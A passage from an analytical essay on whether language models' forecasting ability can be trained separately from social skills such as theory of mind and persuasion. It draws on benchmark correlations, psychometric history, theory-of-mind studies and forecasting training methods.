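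Researchers would also have to separate ability from willingness. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' persuasion test, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of arguing for it in 64% of its attempts. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Counting only attempts in which models argued for the claim changed the test's average correlation with the other persuasion tests from −0.26 to 0.38. Unwillingness can also affect theory-of-mind scores. Four of the models Taubenfeld and colleagues tested declined to name a motive in more than a third of cases, despite instructions to choose.

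### What each result would mean

With 85 independent models, a partial correlation of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.2. That result would suggest that forecasting and social skill are statistically distinct, or nearly so, but not that they can be separated in training. The best forecasting models would probably still have strong social skills, because both skills rise with general capability.

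A clearly positive partial correlation would mean that models that forecast better than expected for their general capability also tend to have better social skills than expected. A shared ability could cause this, but so could developers training hard for both skills, or a capability measure that misses part of general capability. If the correlation shrank when researchers used a broader measure, the incomplete measure would be the more likely explanation.

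A negative partial correlation would encourage a developer who wants a forecaster with little social skill, since it would suggest that some existing models are already relatively strong at forecasting and relatively weak socially. But if the social scores counted refusals as failures, these models might be able to manipulate people and decline to do it.

Forecasting may also be more closely linked to some social skills than to others. If it were linked to theory of mind but not to persuasion, a company that mainly feared manipulation would have less reason to worry about a model that forecasts well than a company that feared being outmanoeuvred.

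## Do the scores rise together because of a shared ability or a shared cause?

If someone ran the missing study and found that forecasting and social skill rise together across models, a company that wanted one skill without the other would still need to know why. Epoch AI's essay on the general component describes two possible reasons that scores rise together.

In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of those abilities.

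AI systems have been narrow at some times and more general at others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from largely unsorted web pages, and then outperformed programs that specialists had built for single language tasks.

If forecasting and social skill depend on a shared ability, nobody could build a strong forecaster with little social skill. If the scores rise together only because developers train both skills, a company could build one by not paying for the social training. The benchmark tables would look almost the same in either case. In the invented table of five models, Model D scores 60% on maths, coding and negotiation, while Model A scores 30% on all three. We can't tell from these scores whether D's developer made one improvement that raised all three or a separate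 improvement for each.

The essay counts the second component, on which Claude models score highest, as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending may be better evidence, since they pay heavily for specialised data and for practice environments that imitate particular industries. This would make less sense if any training raised every skill, though the essay concedes that such training might still generalise well.

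The essay also proposes finding an unusual task that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. This test is hard to run because outsiders rarely know what developers have trained for. If developers were not yet training for forecasting in 2024, the first ForecastBench results came fairly close to such a test. Accuracy in those results did follow general capability, though loosely. But forecasting isn't very unusual, since it depends on knowledge and reasoning that every developer works on.

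### Compute as a shared cause

A strong correlation can arise between two skills that have no effect on each other. In this invented example, $C$ is the logarithm of a model's training compute, $F$ is its forecasting skill and $S$ is its social skill, all in standard deviations from the average model:

$$F = 0.8\,C + 0.6\,u \qquad\qquad S = 0.8\,C + 0.6\,v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else that affects each skill, such as special training. They are unrelated to each other and to compute. Compute is therefore the only link between the skills, and it gives them a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

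Now suppose a developer trains one model on thousands of forecasting questions and raises its $u$ by 1. Its forecasting skill goes up by 0.6, but its social skill doesn't change, because $u$ does not appear in the second equation. Compute is a confounder here, a shared cause that makes the two skills move together although neither affects the other.

If $C$ were a single underlying ability instead of compute, the equations and the correlation would stay the same. But in that case, a developer who improved forecasting by raising $C$ would improve social skill by the same amount.

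The correlation also depends on which models the researchers test. If the spread of compute among them is $s$ times what it was, the correlation becomes

$$r = \frac{0.64\,s^2}{0.64\,s^2 + 0.36}$$

With the skills unchanged, halving the spread lowers the correlation from 0.64 to about 0.31, and doubling the spread raises it to 0.88.

Epoch AI warns that the range of model release dates affects the correlations in its own table. One test, from the evaluator METR, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any two tests would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so another test could more easily rank them differently.

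By similar arithmetic, *SOCIALGYM*'s correlation of about 0.80 between competitive play and general knowledge would fall to about 0.55 among models with half the spread in general knowledge. A company that compared only this year's leading models might find forecasting and persuasion barely related, and make the opposite mistake of concluding that it could train one without the other.

Release date can confound scores even among models with equal compute, because later models also benefit from better data and training methods. Suppose researchers test equal numbers of old and new models, and the two skills are unrelated within each group, but the new models average two standard deviations higher on both. The skills then have a correlation of 0.5 across all the models.

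### Removing the effect of size

If size or compute fully explained the correlations, they should disappear among models of equal size. Kearns checked this on the 4,395 leaderboard models by fitting a curve for each task that predicts its score from the number of parameters, then correlating the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for some pairs became slightly negative.

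Kearns interprets the dominant factor in these data as largely a proxy for model size, but size explains only 47% of the variation in that factor. Size also explains at most 52% of the variation in scores on any one task, so by itself it could produce a correlation of at most about 0.52 between two tasks. The average correlation between tasks is higher, so something besides size must link them.

The scores may rise together because of a shared ability or because of another shared cause, such as the amount and quality of the training text, which the number of parameters does not capture.

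Controlling for compute or model size can also hide a shared ability. Suppose more compute gives a model more of one underlying ability, and that ability raises every score. Among models with equal compute, the ability would hardly vary, so the correlation between forecasting and social skill would disappear, even though the two skills could not be trained separately. A correlation that vanishes after the adjustment is therefore compatible with either a shared ability or separate abilities that both improve with compute.

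Kearns says that his model does not allow conclusions about causes. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), another factor analysis of leaderboard scores, likewise cautions that hidden factors are not causes in the strict sense.

### Related models and similar tests

Suppose a table lists thirty models, ten adapted from each of three base models, and adapting a model barely changes either skill. The table then contains little more information than a table of three models would. With only three models, two unrelated skills have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

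Even models from different companies may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a larger leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

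Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. Even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors, pairs of accurate models agreed more. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Leading models may therefore be growing more alike. If so, scores from a hundred of them are evidence of how the usual way of building a model affects forecasting and social skill, but much weaker evidence of what a developer could achieve by building one differently.

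Shared errors can also affect scores directly, because many tests use a language model as the judge. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own family. If a forecasting test and a social test used the same judge, its biases could make their scores correlate. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format can also have this effect.

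The choice of benchmarks also matters. The ADeLe Team, a group with its own method of evaluating AI, argues that factor analysis works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. But language models change every few months, and collections of benchmarks are far less varied. The team mainly blames these two problems for the disagreement over whether models have one, two or three underlying abilities.

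Their alternative is to define 18 abilities in advance and rate how much of each a question demands. A model's level of an ability then depends on how demanding a question it can answer, and doesn't change when someone adds other models to the comparison. This would avoid the problem of range, but a developer would still need an experiment to find out whether two of the abilities can be trained separately.

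### A causal analysis of benchmark scores

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to infer causes from correlations. They used the same public leaderboard as Kearns and identified the base model behind 3,360 of its 4,576 entries. They treated the base model as a confounder, because a strong one leads to high scores for all its adaptations.

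PCA run separately on the adaptations of each of the eight most common base models gave nearly the same three components for five of them. The components for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model were clearly different. Components computed from the whole leaderboard can therefore hide differences between families.

The causal method assumes that a few hidden capabilities produce the scores in the same way for every base model, and that some capabilities affect others. It first looks for independent sources of variation among the models adapted from each base model. It then searches for a single ordered set of capabilities that fits all the base models, where each capability depends only on those before it. Comparing base models rules out many arrangements that would fit equally well if all the scores were pooled in one table.

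A causal structure with three capabilities fitted four base models well, two from the Llama 3 series and two from Qwen2.5. In this structure, general reasoning improves instruction following, which improves advanced mathematics. General reasoning depends mostly on the compute used in initial training, and later training changes it little.

Jin and colleagues then trained base models on instruction data from IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. These are the scores before and after, in per cent:

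| Base model | Instruction following | Mathematics | Largest change on the other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | +3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | ±1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | −4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | −3 |

The first component of scores on these six benchmarks accounts for 76% of the variance across the leaderboard. Yet the researchers raised scores on one of the six by 17 to 47 points and barely changed the rest. One skill can therefore be trained almost alone even when a general component accounts for most of the variance.

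Forecasting and persuasion may be harder to isolate than instruction following, which depends less on compute than the other capabilities do and improves readily with later training. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with the test, IFEval. According to a blog post, the training data were roughly 500 examples taken from it.

The causal arrows are less convincing than the training results. In the fitted structure for Llama-3-8B, each extra point of instruction following adds 0.27 points to mathematics, so the training should have raised its mathematics score by about 10 points, but the score didn't rise. The link between instruction following and mathematics is also harder to interpret because the capability that Jin and colleagues call instruction following gives the mathematics test a weight of 0.77, compared with 0.93 for IFEval. When they added two more base models, that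 link remained, but the first capability became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. They limit their causal conclusions to the original four base models.

### The same dispute about human intelligence

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether one ability underlies people's test scores. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared schoolchildren's ability to tell apart sounds, lights and weights with estimates of their intelligence, after removing the effects of "irrelevancies", including age and practice.

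Age can confound children's test scores much as release date confounds models' scores. Ten-year-olds outscore six-year-olds on nearly every test, so tests will correlate in any group that mixes the two. In an earlier study of 1,500 schoolchildren that Spearman reviewed, memory span rose more with age than with intelligence.

Spearman explained the correlations by a single general factor, later known as *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson challenged this idea within twelve years, although Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, write that the basic idea went unchallenged for almost a century.

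Spearman's main evidence for a general factor was a pattern in the correlations between tests. If one factor lies behind every test, the table can be arranged so that the correlations shrink steadily towards one corner, with a constant ratio between any two columns. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced almost the same pattern with dice.

In Thomson's experiment, an imaginary boy took ten tests, and his score on each was the total of certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards several, but none counted towards more than five. Tests correlated because they had dice in common. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, and five of the dice were the same, which gives a correlation of

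$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{20 \times 21}} \approx 0.24$$

Thomson and his students threw the whole set of dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. Spearman's formula, which gives a value near 1 when the correlations fit a general factor, gave 1.04 for the dice.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice to get this result. Thomson answered that many other arrangements would also pass, so passing could not prove that a general factor existed. He considered the existence of general ability an open question.

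*A gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, describes how Thomson developed the dice experiment into a "sampling theory". In this theory, each mental test draws on a sample of many small processes, which he called bonds. Suppose forecasting and persuasion each draw on 60 of 100 equally important processes, and share 36 of them. The correlation between the two skills would be 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6. A developer could still improve forecasting alone by working on the 24 processes that persuasion doesn't use, but work on the 36 shared processes would improve both.

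The theory never gained much acceptance. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, list the usual objections. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, although they should draw on few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and backwards should draw on many of the same bonds, yet the two tests correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, but the theory predicts wider harm. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) nevertheless defended the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*.

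### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which improving one ability helps improve others. They compare the mind to a lake. Some lakes do well on every measure, from water quality to the variety of plants and animals. Biologists can explain this by how the parts of an ecosystem affect one another, without assuming a hidden "lake factor". Similarly, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient.

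In their mathematical model, each process grows quickly at first and then levels off. Setting growth to zero in their equation gives the final level:

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the final level of process $i$, $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much process $j$ helps it. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. The $K_i$ averaged 3 and were unrelated to one another, and every $M_{ij}$ was 0.05. Each process therefore ends up near 12, with 3 of its own and 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 9 from the other 15.

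The processes correlated with each other at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well, even though the simulation included no general ability. When the researchers instead removed the mutual help and made the 16 limits correlate at 0.5, as a *g* theorist might, the results were almost the same. In this simplest case the two explanations are statistically equivalent, so we could not distinguish them using adult test scores, however many we had.

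An intervention could help distinguish these explanations. In the equation, raising one process's own limit by 1 raises its final level by 1.14 and every other process's by 0.19, about a sixth as much. Holding one process at zero lowers the others from 12 to 10. If forecasting and social skill worked like this, a developer could mostly separate them with a modest loss in forecasting. But the simulation's weights are arbitrary, and nobody has estimated the weights for these two skills in language models.

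Studies that follow people over time give some support to mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than *g* theory. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight.

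*Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) did not confirm the theory that abilities create the general factor by helping each other develop. The theory predicts that the factor grows stronger during childhood, but data on 5,200 people showed only a weak rise up to about age ten. Much or all of that rise seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took.

### How much should a high correlation change anyone's mind?

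Because so many things can make scores rise together, a high correlation is likely whether or not a developer can train forecasting and social skill apart. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the skills are inseparable after someone observes a high correlation:

$$P(\text{insep.}\mid\text{high}) = \frac{P(\text{high}\mid\text{insep.})\,P(\text{insep.})}{P(\text{high}\mid\text{insep.})\,P(\text{insep.}) + P(\text{high}\mid\text{sep.})\,P(\text{sep.})}$$

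As an illustration, suppose a reader starts out thinking that forecasting and social skill are equally likely to be separable or inseparable. Suppose also that a high correlation between their scores has a probability of 0.95 if the skills are inseparable and 0.80 if they are separable. After seeing a high correlation, the reader should put the probability of inseparability at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

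A low correlation would be more informative. With the same numbers, its probability is 0.05 if the skills are inseparable and 0.20 if they are separable, so it would lower the reader's estimate of the probability that they are inseparable to 20%. This assumes a wide range of models and reliable tests, since a narrow range or noisy scores would produce a low correlation anyway.

The result depends mostly on the 0.80. Someone who thinks compute, release date and developers' broad ambitions have less influence might choose 0.50 and would get 66%. Finding the same correlation in more benchmark tables adds little evidence. Ten independent findings as strong as the first would raise the original 54% to 85%, but tables that contain the same models, or close relatives of them, are far from independent.

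Stronger evidence would be a result that is unlikely if the skills are separable, such as a high correlation among models with similar compute and release dates, from developers who work differently, on tests with different formats and judges. If this result had an 80% chance of appearing when the skills are inseparable and a 30% chance when they are separable, it would raise the probability that they are inseparable from 50% to 73%. A training experiment could provide even stronger evidence, because comparing a model with an earlier version of itself holds its ancestry and initial training fixed. If social skill had a 90% chance of rising along with forecasting when the skills are inseparable and a 10% chance when they are separable, seeing both rise once would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

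## Does forecasting human events require modelling minds?

The 50% probability that forecasting and social skill are inseparable was only an illustrative starting point. Looking at what each task involves gives a better estimate to start from. Some forecasts require knowing only how often an event has happened among many people, while others depend on what one particular person will do. Persuasion requires changing what a person does.

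### Protests and a resignation

A forecaster can use past counts to estimate whether protests in a country will rise by at least 10% next month, without thinking about any protester's mind. This question resembles ForecastBench's dataset questions. In an invented example, a country averages 200 protests a month, and they happen independently of each other. The monthly count then typically differs from the average by about 14, the square root of 200. After a month with 200 protests, a 10% rise means at least 220, which has a probability of about 8%. After a month with 180, it means at least 198, which has a probability of about 57%.

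Real protests aren't independent of one another. A rise in fuel prices can set off hundreds of them, partly because people join once they believe that others will. A forecaster can still estimate the number from what happened after earlier price rises, without knowing why any one person marched. This works less well when a few people's decisions can greatly change the total, such as when a minister withdraws the price rise or a union leader calls off a strike.

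Whether a named leader will resign depends largely on one person's decision. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, in which participants predicted when Nouri al-Maliki would leave office as prime minister of Iraq.

Base rates help here too. If similar prime ministers leave office in 2% of months, 2% is a sensible first guess at the chance that this one will leave in a given month. If a coalition partner then threatens to quit unless the leader goes, and about a third of leaders in that position have resigned within a month, the forecast rises to about 33%, still without any information about this leader's thinking.

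His beliefs and intentions matter from this point on. Say he has a 60% chance of resigning if he believes the threat and a 5% chance if he thinks it is a bluff. A forecaster who can't tell which he believes should say 32.5%. Admitting doubt would weaken him, so he would publicly deny any plan to resign whichever he believed. A cancelled foreign trip or a sudden meeting with his likely successor is better evidence than such a denial.

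A forecaster may be able to predict a leader's resignation without modelling his mind, simply by having learned that leaders who cancel trips in a crisis often resign. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, call this ability associative theory of mind. Causal theory of mind, by contrast, treats beliefs and desires as the causes of behaviour. Associations work well in familiar situations, but a forecaster who understands why leaders cancel trips would know to ignore a cancellation caused by a storm.

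Persuading the leader to resign takes more than forecasting whether he will, which only requires giving a probability. The persuader has to choose words that serve that aim and respond to what the leader says. If the leader says he is staying for the good of his party, the persuader has to judge whether he means it, and perhaps argue that the party would do better without him.

But a good enough forecaster could do much of what a persuader does. The tournament included conditional questions, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear weapon if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee didn't. A system that could answer such questions about the leader could estimate his chance of resigning after each of a thousand draft messages, and a simple program could pick the best one.

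This would work only if the forecasts captured the effects of a message. For example, the committee might add names to the sanctions list mainly when a test already looks likely. Tests would then be more common after new sanctions even if the sanctions didn't provoke them.

### Inferring a belief without using it

Language models can often infer what someone believes and still fail to predict what that person will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested 21 models on 1,147 two-sentence stories, which language models wrote and human annotators checked. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. These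 are the percentages that five of the models got right:

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A score of 15% is much worse than guessing, so GPT-4o was making the same mistake repeatedly. It seems to have treated the characters as if they knew everything in the story. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

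This mistake could also make a political forecast wrong. If a leader's aides are hiding bad polling from him, a model given the polls may predict that he will resign, even though he still thinks he is winning.

The models often had information about what the person knew but didn't use it. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about the person's knowledge into the prompt, its score rose from 67% to 97% for predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% for judging it. The same reminder raised GPT-4o's judgment score to only 42%.

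Across the 21 models, the published scores for inferring knowledge and predicting behaviour have a rank correlation of about 0.69, close to that of a typical pair of benchmarks. Even with this correlation, a model can do much better on one task than the other. GPT-5 was almost perfect at inferring knowledge but wrong more than a third of the time when predicting behaviour.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and today's leading models may do better. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), a newer study, tested three smaller models. On the *SimpleToM* stories, the models were 21 to 72 percentage points more accurate at inferring what a character knows than at applying that inference. On a second test, OpenToM, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at the applied questions. The size of the gap depends heavily on the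 test.

### Is there a model of minds behind the good answers?

A model could also predict behaviour correctly without a general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving GPT-4o the same problem presented in two different ways.

In the first, a man named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers created 243 cases by varying the contents, what Jason believes about them and which fruit he likes, then asked GPT-4o which container he would open. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains only fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions fitted this rule better than simpler rules that ignored his beliefs, his desires or the distance.

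The second version replaced the containers with two films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and one in 90, and the types of fruit with film genres, action and romance. Every case had an exact counterpart in the first version. If GPT-4o applied one set of principles to both, its answers should have matched almost perfectly, but its predictions of actions in the two versions correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers told it what the person did, the correlation was 0.78 for questions about what he believed and 0.18 for questions about what he liked.

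GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each version. When it inferred from an action that Jason liked apples, it did not reliably predict that action when told that he liked apples.

Some of the mismatch between versions may be reasonable, because waiting for a later film could seem a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, but that doesn't easily explain the 0.18. The result also covers only the May 2024 version of one model. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to do similarly but didn't test any.

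This suggests that a model can forecast people's behaviour quite well in familiar situations using a patchwork of associations. Its forecasts would be least reliable when a leader faces a situation with few precedents.

### Persuading without modelling the listener

Moore and colleagues found that persuasion can also work without much theory of mind. In their experiment, a persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four of the nine relevant facts. If it learns two particular facts, it will choose the persuader's proposal, but if it learns all four, it will choose another. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and hold back others.

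The first target was a program that responded only to relevant facts and ignored rhetoric. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it was given the target's information and preferences. When it had to find these out by asking, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

When people replaced the program as targets, o3 persuaded them better than human persuaders did. Its lead was statistically significant only when it had information about the target's knowledge and values, so knowing these may have helped. But o3 could influence real people despite being poor at working out what a target needed to hear. This fits the earlier finding that much of AI's advantage over expert debaters came from supplying more information faster.

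So a developer can't make a model unpersuasive just by making it bad at theory of mind, and being good at theory of mind doesn't guarantee that a model will be persuasive.

### What makes people good forecasters

Mellers and colleagues followed 743 forecasters for two years as they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 world events. These are the correlations between accuracy and various measures:

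| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often they updated their forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The researchers assigned people to teams and training at random, so both probably caused some of the improvement. The training taught people to start from comparable past cases and to avoid common errors such as wishful thinking, but it didn't teach them to read others better.

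These results can't show that theory of mind is unimportant, because the researchers didn't test for it. They found that people who were good at one kind of question tended to be good at others. But they grouped the questions by format, region and duration, and did not separate those whose outcome depended on one person's decision.

Intelligence could indirectly link forecasting and modelling minds. *General Intelligence (g), ACT Scores, and Theory of Mind* (Coyle, Elpers and colleagues, 2018) compared American students' results on a college admissions test with their results on two theory-of-mind tests, one about reading emotions from people's eyes and one about a short story. General intelligence correlated at about 0.34 with each theory-of-mind test, but at 0.65 with a latent factor representing what the two tests have in common.

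The single-test figure is lower because each test is a noisy measure of that factor. The correlation between the two tests was only 0.27.

If intelligence were the only connection between theory of mind and forecasting, these figures and the tournament's suggest that the correlation with forecasting accuracy would be very weak, at about 0.22 × 0.34 = 0.07 for a single theory-of-mind test and 0.14 for the latent factor. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different people and different measures of intelligence. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, also question whether general intelligence causes theory-of-mind scores at all.

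### Reading other traders

Financial markets provide more direct evidence. *Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”* (Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts, 2010) studied how people interpret markets where some traders are insiders, who know more than others about what a stock will pay. Other people can try to infer what the insiders know from their orders. People who were better at predicting price changes in such markets also scored higher on two theory-of-mind tests.

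The *Internet Appendix for ‘Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”’* also describes brain scans of 18 people watching replays of trading. When insiders were present, areas associated with theory of mind responded more strongly to price movements. Areas associated with mathematical reasoning showed no significant difference, though a sample of 18 could easily miss a real difference.

The test of forecasting skill had only 43 participants, so Corgnet, Deck and colleagues ran a larger study, reported in *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets* (2021). They showed 125 people recordings of 60 markets and asked for the probability that the asset was worth 50, 240 or 490. Their main measure of theory of mind was how well people predicted the movements of animated shapes, since people tend to see intentions in such movements.

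People who did well on this test made better forecasts when prices were close to the asset's true value, provided the display showed more than a basic price chart. When prices were far from that value, they did worse with the most detailed display, although this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.064). Theory of mind may have hurt their forecasts in this case by leading them to see intentions in random trading.

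Scores on the shapes test had almost no correlation with cognitive ability (−0.04), unlike scores on the tests in Coyle and colleagues' study. Whether people's theory of mind correlates with their general intelligence seems to depend on how researchers measure theory of mind.

Corgnet and colleagues found that people with more manipulative personalities made better forecasts when prices were misleading. They had predicted this, on the theory that such people expect others to be deceptive too. The finding links forecasting to willingness to manipulate rather than skill at it.

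AI agents also have some ability to learn from other traders' behaviour. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), three agents each received private clues that together revealed whether an asset would pay 1 or 0, and then traded it. The median market price of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the two easier versions and 0.73 in the third. In the hardest, where agents had to reason about what others thought about others' clues, it was 0.5, no better than chance.

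Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better in the first three versions but not in the hardest. More capable agents also made larger profits. This suggests that the ability to infer what others know from their actions improves with general capability, though the hardest version is more like a logic puzzle than like judging a politician's intentions.

### Why people are an uncertain guide to models

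Nearly every adult can infer other people's beliefs fairly well. Because adults differ so little in this skill, theory of mind might not predict who was most accurate in the tournament, even if accurate forecasting required it. Language models vary far more, from some that can't follow a simple false-belief story to others that rarely get one wrong.

People also forecast under limits that models don't share. The best predictor of accuracy in the tournament was how often people updated their forecasts. That depends on motivation and free time, but a developer can set a model to update every hour.

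Finally, people may find it easiest to predict a leader's resignation by imagining what they would do in the leader's place. A language model can instead draw on written accounts of thousands of resignations. Theory of mind could therefore matter more for a human forecaster than for an AI answering the same question.

### What a forecaster without social skill would lose

A forecaster with no social skill could plausibly do well on questions about protest totals, prices, economic statistics and short-term disease counts. It could also forecast many elections, because voters tell pollsters how they intend to vote. It would struggle most with resignations, negotiations and decisions to go to war, where a few people decide and have reasons to hide their intentions.

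The resignation example gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a forecaster loses by not modelling the leader's beliefs. If the leader is equally likely to believe the threat or to think it is a bluff, a forecaster who always says 32.5% has an expected Brier score of 0.219. One who judges his belief correctly four times out of five would say 49% or 16%, depending on that judgement, and would have an expected score of 0.192.

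The difference of 0.027 is about the same as the gap between superforecasters and the public in ForecastBench's 2024 results. If one question in five were like this, ignoring the leader's mind would worsen the average score by only about 0.005. For a government that mainly wanted to know what foreign leaders would do, the average might worsen by most of the 0.027.

The loss would be smaller if a prediction market covered the question, because the price would already reflect other people's judgements about the leader. But governments also want forecasts about secret talks and obscure officials, which few markets cover.

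Removing only the ability to persuade should reduce accuracy much less, since a forecaster doesn't need to choose words or adapt to replies. Someone could still use the forecaster's conditional forecasts to choose persuasive messages. A company could refuse to forecast how named people would respond to particular messages, but it would then also have to refuse a mediator who wanted to know whether a general would accept a ceasefire offer.

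## Does training one skill raise the other?

Much of forecasting seems to need little social skill, but training a model to forecast might still unintentionally improve its social skill. Testing the model's social skill before and after the training would show whether this happens, because little else differs between the two versions, whereas different finished models differ in many ways. Jin and colleagues used this design when they trained models to follow instructions, and found that the models' other scores barely changed.

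No published experiment appears to have trained a language model in either forecasting or social skill and then tested whether the other improved. Several groups have trained one of the two skills, but they measured the effect on something else.

### How a model learns from resolved questions

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that trains models on live questions in a daily cycle:

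1. **Question.** At eight in the evening, the system collects 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F.
2. **Forecast.** The model searches the web at least once and gives a probability. It makes four separate attempts at each question, which differ by chance.
3. **Outcome.** The next evening, the system looks up what happened. It could not find about 36% of the answers in time and dropped those questions.
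4. **Reward.** Each attempt earns the negative of its squared error, so a smaller error means a higher reward.
5. **Update.** The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The reward is

$$r = -(p - z)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $z$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the four attempts give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. The 80% attempt did 0.26 better than average, so the update favours the searches and reasoning that led to it. If the event hadn't happened, the update would have favoured the 20% attempt.

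A bad forecast can get a high reward on one question by luck, but over many questions, reporting honest probabilities gets the highest average reward. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, always saying 70% gets an average reward of −0.21, while always saying 90% gets −0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

The update step can spoil this property. A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), normally divides each attempt's advantage over the average by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, showed that the division pushes the model towards a different probability:

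$$\tilde{q}_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

Here $q_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence the model has found, and $\sigma_k$ is how much the rewards of its attempts would vary if $k$ happened. (The full formula adds a small constant to each $\sigma$.) Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. The rewards vary about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The update then pushes the forecasts towards 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2/4), or 94%.

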